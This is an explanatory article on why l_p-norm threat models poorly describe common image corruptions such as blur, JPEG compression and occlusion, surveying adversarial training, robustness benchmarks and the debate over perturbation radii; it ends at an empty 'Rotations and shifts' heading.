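# Why l_p-norm threat models fail to describe common image corruptions such as blur, compression and occlusion

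## What a norm-based threat model assumes, and what a corruption is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Classifiers that do well on clean photographs often fail on altered ones. In an adversarial example, an attacker has made tiny changes, nearly invisible to people, that are tailored to make a particular classifier answer wrongly. Common corruptions are unintended damage, such as blur from a moving camera, JPEG compression artefacts, or mud on the lens.

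A threat model defines what an attacker may do to a classifier's input. The usual one permits any change smaller than a fixed limit, with size measured by an l_p norm, a formula that turns all the pixel changes into a single number. Blur, compression and occlusion fit this rule badly. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that common corruptions lie very far from the clean image in l_p distance. Yet a person looking at the corrupted image usually names the same object as before. Researchers disagree about what follows. Some regard the l_p rule as a sound first test but not a full measure of robustness. Others want a threat measure based on the correct label instead of the size of the change, and a third group would describe each corruption by its own parameters.

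### Images, perturbations and norms

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and most classifiers for it take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, has pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. A picture's values, listed in one row, form a vector x with d entries. The classifier is a function h that takes x, uses a network to compute a score for every class, and returns the label of the class with the highest score.

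A perturbation δ is the difference between a changed picture and the original, one number for each pixel and colour channel. Its l_p norm, for any p of at least 1, is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Two cases do most of the work in this field:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The l_2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l_0 "norm", also used in papers, is the number of values that change, though it is not mathematically a norm.

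The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on p. Adding 8/255 (eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file) to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes it very slightly brighter. This perturbation has an l_infinity norm of about 0.031 and an l_2 norm of about 1.74. Turning only one black pixel white gives an l_2 norm of √3, about 1.73, so the two changes are practically the same size in l_2. The single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in l_infinity and about a thousand times smaller in l_0 (3 values against 3,072).

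The norm ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Kireev and colleagues also require, as is usual, that x + δ remain a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. Most work uses one of a few conventional radii. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, fixes ε at 8/255 for l_infinity and 0.5 for l_2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for l_infinity on ImageNet. An l_2 perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 2.3/255.

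### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

The norm ball is one instance of a more general scheme set out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025). A threat function d(x, δ) assigns a nonnegative number to each perturbation δ at each image x. A threat model combines such a function with a limit ε and permits every perturbation with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. The l_p threat model uses d(x, δ) = ‖δ‖_p, which does not depend on x.

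Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. A picture that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, because the zero perturbation is always in the ball. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for any network of interest; Croce and colleagues note that for l_p balls the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks, which are procedures that search the ball for a perturbation that causes an error. A picture counts as a success if the attacks find no such perturbation, but they may have missed one, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper bound. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and runs each one only on the pictures for which the earlier attacks failed. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far too low.

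Adversarial training tries to raise robust accuracy by putting the attack inside the training loop. An early version appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). One could train on random noise from within the l_infinity ball, but that paper describes such noise as very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples, since a random direction is seldom a harmful one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure the form that most later work uses:

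$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label of x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted perturbation that produces the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images.

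The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent. It starts from the picture, or from a random point in the ball around it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. For an l_infinity ball it then moves every value by a small step α up or down, according to the sign of its gradient entry. If the result has left the ball, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest permitted point; for l_infinity this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Then it repeats:

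$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where Π is the projection. With a single step of size ε, this becomes the fast gradient sign method, which, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), aims at speed and not at the smallest possible perturbation. There is no guarantee that the repeated version finds the true maximum either. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from each of two datasets, and the final losses for a given picture clustered tightly, without outliers. That is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse perturbations in the ball, though it does not rule out isolated ones.

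The min-max formula does not require a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues wrote it for an arbitrary set of allowed perturbations, chose the l_infinity ball for their experiments, and named better notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later work. If the loss is small for every perturbation in the ball, none of them fools the network, but this guarantee does not cover a blur that lies outside the ball.

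### What the norm ball takes for granted

Muthukumar and colleagues describe l_p threats as task-agnostic, isotropic and global. These three assumptions are easy to overlook, and the way people use the norm ball adds a fourth.

An l_p threat model assigns the same threat value to any two perturbations with the same norm, whatever they do to the picture. Suppose a few dark pixels form a stroke that turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. If the same pixel changes are scattered as specks instead, the digit is still a 3, but every l_p norm is the same, because the formula adds up the individual changes (or takes their maximum) without accounting for which pixels are neighbours. Reversing the sign of every change also leaves the norm the same, so darkening a region and brightening it by the same amount count equally.

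This is what "isotropic" means in this debate. In geometry, the word has a stricter meaning, that a ball looks the same after any rotation, which is true only for l_2. An l_infinity ball is a cube, and its corners are much further from the centre than the middles of its faces are. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes a single value can have a Euclidean length of at most 0.031, while one that changes every value can reach 1.74. An l_infinity ball therefore extends further in some directions than in others, measured by Euclidean distance, but those directions don't depend on what the picture shows.

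The l_p ball is also the same around every picture. The stroke that turned a 3 into an 8 hardly matters on a picture that already shows an 8, but an l_p threat model gives it the same threat value on both. Weighting the pixels, for instance so that changes near the centre count more, would make the measure depend on direction, but Muthukumar and colleagues observe that a norm with fixed weights is still the same for every picture.

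The norm also does not depend on the classes. The same norm ball applies to a classifier that separates animals from vehicles and to one that separates terrier breeds, although a blur that removes coat texture is harmless to the first task and may make the second impossible.

Finally, a benchmark applies one radius to all pictures in a dataset, by convention rather than because the definition of a norm requires it. Croce and colleagues say that they take their radii from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input within the ball. For this to hold without exception, the shared radius must be small enough for the picture that is easiest to turn into another class.

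### The correct label and the predicted label

Discussions of robustness often confuse whether a perturbation changes the correct label, the one a competent observer would give, with whether it changes the model's prediction. Muthukumar and colleagues separate the two by writing h* for an ideal function that always returns the correct label and h for the actual classifier. A perturbation δ of an image x is label-preserving when h*(x + δ) = h*(x) and label-changing otherwise, regardless of the classifier. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, there are four cases.

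| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | Correct | Error: the classifier reacted to an irrelevant change |
| **Correct label changes** | Error: the classifier missed a relevant change | Correct, if it moves to the new label |

Muthukumar and colleagues use "adversarial" only for the top-right case. Under their definition, a perturbation that changes the label cannot be adversarial, and the ideal function h* has no adversarial perturbations.

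Robust accuracy does not distinguish perturbations that preserve the correct label from those that change it. It compares the prediction at x + δ with the correct label at x, so, as Muthukumar and colleagues stress, it measures stability rather than correctness. The two coincide if the ball is small enough to contain only label-preserving perturbations. Once the ball contains a label-changing perturbation, a classifier can achieve perfect robust accuracy only by misclassifying the perturbed image.

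### Generating blur, compression and occlusion

A corruption is a function c that takes a picture x and a severity s and returns another picture. Subtracting the original always gives a perturbation, δ = c_s(x) − x, whose norm can be computed. But δ depends on x, because the same blur at the same strength changes each picture differently. A corruption therefore differs from a norm ball, which is a fixed set of perturbations that can be specified before seeing a picture. The Python library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code behind the standard corruption benchmarks, with all the settings, which makes it easy to follow how the corruptions are produced.

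Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table of weights is the kernel k, and the operation is a convolution:

$$c(x)_{i,j}=\sum_{u,v}k_{u,v}\,x_{i-u,\,j-v},\qquad \sum_{u,v}k_{u,v}=1.$$

The kind of blur depends on the shape of the kernel. In Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance, and their standard deviation rises from 1 pixel at severity 1 to 6 pixels at severity 5 on ImageNet-sized images. Defocus blur, the effect of an out-of-focus lens, averages over a disc whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. Motion blur averages along a line at a random angle. Some effects called blur need more than one kernel. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, and frosted-glass blur swaps pixels with random neighbours between two passes of Gaussian blur.

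Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it leaves a region of uniform colour unchanged but greatly alters a sharp edge. At a boundary between pure black and pure white, the mildest Gaussian blur in the ImageNet settings lowers the white pixels along the boundary from 1 to about 0.7 and raises the black ones from 0 to about 0.3. A change of 0.3 is about nineteen times the usual l_infinity radius for ImageNet, so a single such edge anywhere in the picture puts the perturbation outside the ball. The same blur applied to a photograph of an empty sky might stay inside it.

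JPEG compression works on spatial frequencies. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 values, and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine (the discrete cosine transform). It divides each pattern's coefficient by a number from a table, larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones, and rounds the result to a whole number. Rounding discards information, and many fine patterns round to zero. A quality setting scales the table. The decoder multiplies the rounded numbers by the same table and reassembles the picture, now with faint ripples near edges and, at low quality, visible block boundaries. The perturbation is the rounding error, converted from frequencies back into pixels. Its size depends on how much fine detail the picture had, and compressing a picture a second time at the same quality changes it little. In the YAMLE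 code, the corruption saves the picture as a JPEG file and opens it again, at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 for the five severities on ImageNet-sized pictures.

Occlusion replaces part of the picture with something else. With a mask m that equals 1 on the covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a covering pattern v,

$$c(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot v,\qquad \delta=m\odot(v-x),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask bounds the number of values that change, but each of them can change by any amount up to the full range. How far depends on the contrast: brown mud on a tree trunk gives a small perturbation and the same mud on snow a large one. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels covers one sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 picture. If it shifts each covered value by 0.5, the l_2 norm is about 6.9, nearly fourteen times the standard radius, and whether the label survives depends on what was under the patch. The "spatter"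 corruption draws its mask at random. It smooths a field of random noise and keeps the places where the result exceeds a threshold; at severities 4 and 5 it fills them with mud brown, while at lower severities it adds a watery tint instead.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, which makes 75 versions. The paper also provides one extra type per category of corruption, so that people can tune their methods without using the test corruptions.

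| Category | The 15 test corruptions | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

ImageNet-C covers occlusion poorly. Its snow and frost corruptions partly hide the object, but the only corruption that resembles an opaque obstruction, spatter, is one of the extras. As a result, there is more evidence about blur and JPEG compression than about occlusion. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) lists occlusions, translations and rotations as missing from ImageNet-C and gives that as a reason for building another benchmark. Muthukumar and colleagues later created an occlusion category from spatter and three corruptions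 from a newer collection: a checkerboard of cut-out squares, sparkles and inverse sparkles.

The images keep their original labels at every severity. That is mostly reasonable, but Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as running "from negligible to pulverizing", and at the highest severity some pictures may no longer show anything a person could name. ImageNet-C also stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every picture has slight compression in addition to its named corruption. In the code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* mirrors, the instructions strongly recommend these stored files over newly computed corruptions, so that every evaluation uses identical pictures.

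For scoring, Hendrycks and Dietterich take a classifier that has not trained on the test corruptions and record its error rate E at each severity s of each corruption c. Since some corruptions are much harder than others, they divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a widely used 2015 network, has an mCE of 76.7%, and its scores for defocus blur (75%) and JPEG compression (77%) are nearly equal. These scores are relative to AlexNet's error, so they don't show that defocus blur is harder than JPEG compression. AlexNet misclassifies 82.0% of defocused images and 60.7% of JPEG ones, so ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly 62% and 47%, compared with 23.9% of clean images. A second score, the relative mCE, first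 subtracts each network's clean error, so it measures how much accuracy a network loses under corruption. ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of ResNet-50's apparent gain in corruption robustness over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean images.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to small images. According to the dataset's record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the file for each corruption starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. Croce and colleagues omit the comparison with AlexNet and report corruption accuracy, which is the plain average over corruptions and severities. An l_p evaluation would instead measure worst-case accuracy. Kireev and colleagues also average accuracy over the five severities.

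The severity levels are hand-picked settings for each corruption and image size, and they are not based on any norm. Fog and JPEG compression at severity 3 may differ in pixel distance or difficulty. The levels also differ between benchmarks. The harshest JPEG setting for CIFAR-10-sized images is quality 40, which is milder than the quality 25 used for severity 1 at ImageNet size.

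## The case for the norm ball as a first test

Defenders of the norm ball claim that a classifier should at least keep its answer when a picture has hardly changed, and that an exactly defined set of tiny changes is a good place to check this. They do not claim that the norm ball describes blur or occlusion.

### Changes too small to record

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* bases the original argument on how computers store pictures and doesn't mention attackers. An ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each value, so it discards any detail smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that and the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer, since the sensor or the file would have discarded the difference. The l_infinity norm is the natural choice because it measures the largest change to any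 single value, which is what this argument limits.

The same paper explains why classifiers fail anyway. Take the simplest case, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by its sign. The most damaging perturbation in an l_infinity ball moves every value by ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. These small pushes add up:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,d,$$

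where m is the average size of a weight. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and ε = 1/255, the sum can shift by about 590 times the average weight, although no single value has moved by more than one step of the file format. On one photograph, a perturbation of about that size was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time.

The formula also shows how robustness within a norm ball can be proved. If the weighted sum at x is further from zero than ε Σ|w_i|, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer, and researchers can establish this without running an attack. Deep networks have no such short formula, but researchers can still state what they would have to prove. They can't do this for the set of all perturbations that leave an object recognisable, because nobody can write that set down.

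The paper's experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a far larger radius of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps in an image file. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on clean digits got 99% wrong under attack. This radius is too large to justify by precision. The paper instead argues that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so they stay distinguishable after a shift of 0.25, and that people can easily read the altered digits. That defence is specific to MNIST, whereas the argument from precision applies to any picture.

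### An exact rule makes claims testable

Mądry and colleagues criticised earlier defences for not making clear which class of attacks they ruled out. They called robustness against well-defined sets of attacks a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. A norm ball suits this plan because it is easy to compute with. For example, a program can project a perturbation δ that lies outside an l_2 ball of radius ε back onto the ball by multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

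*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) adds an argument from scientific method. A claim of robustness needs a stated threat model so that everybody knows what would refute it. Otherwise the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unlimited attacker can replace the whole picture. If researchers claim that a defence withstands l_2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds within an l_infinity radius of 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it does not refute their claim.

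They also give a reason to search for the worst case even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. If a strong attack finds nothing, that is good evidence against accidental failures too, but only within the set searched.

### Necessary, but for what?

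Carlini and colleagues call the norm ball highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They still defend its use, arguing that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, although success inside the ball does not imply success under those threats. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small l_p perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

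Let B be the norm ball and S the set of all perturbations that preserve an image's label. If B lies entirely inside S, a classifier that is right everywhere in S must be right everywhere in B, so one error in B proves that the classifier is not fully robust. Correct answers in B do not show how the classifier performs on the rest of S, which includes most blurs and JPEG artefacts.

Passing the norm-ball test is necessary for a model that must be right on every label-preserving change, which is the standard a resourceful attacker imposes, but not for one that only has to do well on corrupted photographs. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training still classifies roughly half of the JPEG-compressed pictures in ImageNet-C correctly, while an attacker can often reduce ordinary networks to chance accuracy with perturbations people barely notice. Someone who only cares about dirty lenses and low-quality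 compression could reasonably skip the test.

### How RobustBench ranks defences

One fixed rule also makes defences comparable in principle, but many published defences only made the usual attacks fail, for instance by hiding the gradients those attacks follow, without making the classifier robust. To deal with this, Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any classifier that has generally zero gradients, uses randomness when it answers, or solves an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack reliably measures the robustness of such classifiers.

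The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves at the fixed radius. Three of its four component attacks follow gradients, and the fourth only queries the network's outputs. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the site records the lower accuracy as that model's "best known robust accuracy". The benchmark treats common corruptions as a separate problem, with their own leaderboard.

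In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench's leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at the l_infinity radius of 8/255. In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the top figure was 73.71%, from a 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced this to 73.10%, and it ranked second on the lower figure.

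For ImageNet, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison of RobustBench models with ordinary ones, lists a MeanSparse network in first place.

| Test | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel, July 2026 |
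| ImageNet, l_infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel, July 2026 |

Both MeanSparse scores in the table come from AutoAttack alone and are probably a little high. On RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, an adapted attack lowered another MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere. Even so, the norm ball still leaves much room for improvement, since after a decade of work the best listed CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of pictures under changes of at most 8/255.

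Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. The leading robust ImageNet model is 12.2 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 91.0%. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but when Bunzel compares each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average loss is still 8.5 points.

### Which attackers need tiny changes?

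Many papers justify the norm ball by presenting small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to this justification in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real system whose attackers must make changes that nobody can notice, and found no compelling case.

Gilmer and colleagues give everyday examples. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will accept cropping or a filmed television screen. Spammers create their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but they point out that knocking the sign over is much easier. In most of these cases the attacker must preserve some content or avoid looking suspicious, and neither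 requirement limits the l_p norm of the change.

They also tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues built to withstand l_infinity perturbations up to 0.3 on MNIST, and that nobody had broken under those rules. One attack changed only background pixels at least a few pixels away from the strokes, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle, like a scratch or a wire in front of the lens, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. By the rule of Carlini and colleagues, neither attack breaks the defence, because Mądry and colleagues never claimed that it covered such changes. But a person can still read these digits, and an attacker who needs to preserve the content has no reason to follow the rule.

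Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. The leading ImageNet model in the table misclassifies about 21% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 9% for the best ordinary classifier.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and the 2014 paper, dissents from the last point within the critique itself. He argues that what matters for security is how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that one should choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. Suppose they are present for a share p of the inputs. If A is clean accuracy and R accuracy under attack, a defended model beats an undefended one when

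$$p>\frac{A_{\text{undef}}-A_{\text{def}}}{(A_{\text{undef}}-A_{\text{def}})+(R_{\text{def}}-R_{\text{undef}})}.$$

The critique gives a threshold of 7.1% for one defence of the time. With the 2026 ImageNet figures, the threshold is 12.2/(12.2 + 62.1), or about 16%, if the undefended model gets nothing right under attack. That would be a lot of attackers for most photo applications, and the calculation also assumes that they all stay inside the ball.

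In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) goes further than Gilmer and colleagues and proposes dropping the bound altogether. He argues that errors from visible changes matter just as much and are perhaps more common, so he would count any change that causes an error while preserving the correct label, including blur and occlusion. This describes the goal better than a norm ball does, but it gives no procedure for deciding which changes preserve the label, which is the difficulty the ball was meant to avoid.

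### A research problem, not a security specification

Much of the criticism is compatible with the defenders' position. Gilmer and colleagues report that l_p perturbations were meant as a toy problem in the 2014 paper, easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. They describe the ball as a device for label propagation, which lets researchers automatically label a new picture because it is close to a labelled one. They ask authors either to name a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for studying small perturbations. Goodfellow gives one in a footnote, defending such work as basic research into how networks fail.

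This reply answers the complaint about motives, but the toy problem is useful only if its solutions carry over to more realistic problems. Gilmer and colleagues thought in 2018 that they did not, because the best methods optimised performance inside the ball. They also worried about the measurements, since later work had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Those refutations can be read as a success for an exact rule. RobustBench has since made it harder to overestimate robustness, though the MeanSparse corrections show that this still happens.

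### When the radius grows

The strength of the case for the norm ball depends on ε. At 1/255 it is very strong, because a classifier should not react to differences below the precision of its input, whatever the picture shows. At the standard radii of 4/255 and 8/255, an image file can record the changes, so the argument from precision no longer applies. The case then depends on the weaker assumption that nobody would classify the changed picture differently. That is reasonable for most photographs, though it may fail for a few pictures that are already close to another class.

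The argument fails at much larger radii. For l_infinity, it fails at ε = 0.5, where every picture's ball contains the same uniform grey image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10%. Failing the test would then no longer indicate a fault in the classifier.

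Corruptions need radii of about this size. Even the mildest ImageNet blur needs about 0.3 at a sharp edge, and an opaque patch can need more. But within an l_infinity ball of radius 0.3, an attacker can also turn every value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same grey, which would erase most of an ordinary photograph. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues noticed that, for every p, a ball large enough to include their altered but still readable digits would also include images of other digits.

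## The case that no radius can be right

Some critics think no radius separates the changes a classifier should ignore from the changes it should notice. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an altered picture to look like the original. If it isn't necessary, some pictures outside the radius still look like the original, and the threat model leaves out changes that a classifier ought to withstand. If it isn't sufficient, some pictures within the radius don't look like the original. The threat model then requires the classifier to keep its answer on pictures that people would label differently, and adversarial training may teach it mistakes.

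Sharif and colleagues write about whether two pictures look alike, but they test this by asking people what the pictures show. Their argument therefore also applies to whether two pictures have the same correct label.

### The argument in exact form

Take one picture x, and call a radius ε right for x if the norm ball contains every label-preserving perturbation and no label-changing one. Suppose that x has a label-preserving perturbation a and a label-changing perturbation b with

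$$\|a\|\ \ge\ \|b\|.$$

If ε ≥ ‖b‖, the ball wrongly includes b. If ε < ‖b‖, then ε < ‖a‖ as well, so the ball wrongly excludes a. These cases cover every radius, so none is right. The proof only compares two numbers, so it works for every p and for any other distance between pictures.

The stroke and the scattered specks on the handwritten 3 are such a pair, so no l_p ball is right for that digit.

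*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls a distance misaligned with the correct label when such pairs exist. It writes ε*(x) for the norm of the smallest perturbation that moves x into another class. If the radius is below ε*(x), a classifier can pass the test and still fail on a, which the test doesn't cover. A classifier can pass at a radius above ε*(x) only by giving x's label to an input from another class, so defenders have good reason to choose small radii, as they usually do.

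The claim that the norm condition is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for preserving an image's class also needs qualifying. No perturbation smaller than ε*(x) reaches another class, so the condition is sufficient at a small enough radius, though not necessary. The critics' point is that no choice of ε makes the condition both necessary and sufficient.

The harm an oversized radius does depends on the classifier. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified task with one feature that matches the correct label about 90% of the time and many others that are only weakly related to it. An attack on an ordinary classifier exploits the weak features without changing the correct label, but an attack on a robust classifier has to alter the strong feature, which changes the correct label too. If real classifiers behave like this, an oversized radius is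 a tolerable test for ordinary classifiers but starts to penalise correct answers as classifiers become more robust.

A single radius for a whole dataset is even easier to refute, because a and b can then come from different pictures. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each picture, but point out that setting it would require either an automatic method or asking people about every picture. A threshold just below ε*(x) would avoid the guaranteed errors, but it would still exclude a whenever a and b come from the same picture.

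### A rose hip at 240/255

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the argument with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. They separately apply Gaussian noise, motion blur and a saturation change, each with an l_infinity norm of 240/255, and the picture still shows a rose hip. A fourth perturbation with the same norm turns it into a picture of another class.

They also describe what happens as the perturbations grow. The noise and the fourth perturbation start at the same, smaller norm, and neither changes the label. Scaling both by the same factor keeps their norms equal, but eventually the fourth perturbation changes the label while the noise still does not. Any ball that contains the scaled noise then also contains the label-changing perturbation.

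The example is less striking once we consider that the l_infinity norm measures only the largest change to any one value. A change of 240/255 is close to the maximum of 1 and sixty times the usual ImageNet radius, but almost any strong alteration of a high-contrast photograph will change at least one value by that much. The equal norms therefore show that l_infinity hardly distinguishes between large changes. The four altered pictures may still differ in their l_2 distance from the original.

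Tramèr and colleagues give l_2 examples in which a perturbation of norm 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of norm 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise with the same l_2 norm leaves the original animal in place in each case. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, noise of norm 19 changes each value by only about 0.05, whereas the changes that add the pineapple are concentrated where the bird was.

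Some researchers conclude from such examples only that p should be chosen carefully. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. He found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 with an l_2 distance of 3.21. Under l_0, l_1 (the sum of all absolute changes) and l_2, some digits of other classes were closer to an original than a noisy copy of it was. But the l_infinity distances between these different digits were 1.0 and 0.996, practically the maximum, so a limit on l_infinity can allow a lot of noise without allowing another digit from the dataset. This is a fair argument for l_infinity if noise is the only concern, but it does not help with blur or small shifts.

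### Why ordinary corruptions are large

A single sharp edge is enough for a harmless Gaussian blur to take an image outside the l_infinity ball. Even a blur that only averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes the pixels on either side of a vertical black-white edge by 1/3, about 21 times the limit of 4/255. Photographs seldom have pure black beside pure white, but blurring an edge with half that contrast still changes those pixels by more than ten times the limit.

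The l_2 norm of the change made by blurring depends on the length of the edges in the picture. If one such edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 picture, the blur changes two columns of 32 pixels, or 192 color values, by 1/3 each. The l_2 norm is then √192/3, or about 4.6, which is about nine times the standard radius of 0.5. More edges make the norm larger, even though a detailed picture may remain easier to recognize after blurring than one with little detail.

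Occlusion can be compared with a change of brightness. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 picture and contains 7,500 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, its l_2 norm is

$$\sqrt{7500\times 0.5^2}\approx 43.3.$$

Brightening the whole picture by 0.1, which barely affects anyone's ability to recognise what it shows, gives

$$\sqrt{150528\times 0.1^2}\approx 38.8.$$

So the patch and the slight brightening are nearly the same size in l_2. In l_infinity the patch is five times as large as the brightening, and in l_0 the brightening is twenty times as large as the patch.

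Whatever the value of p, the l_p norm doesn't depend on what the patch covers. The same pixel changes can hide a small bird completely or, if they fall on empty sky, leave it in full view.

One could repair this case by counting only the pixels that belong to the object. Muthukumar and colleagues note that l_p threat models can incorporate such a mask, since they work pixel by pixel, and programs can now draw the masks automatically. A patch on the sky would then have a threat of zero. But a person or program would have to find the object in every picture, and the mask would not help with blur, which also alters the object's own edges. Borji objects that norms treat all pixels alike, although pixels on edges and in conspicuous regions matter more. However, giving edges more weight would make a mild blur measure as even larger, because blur changes pixels most at edges.

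### Rotations and shifts

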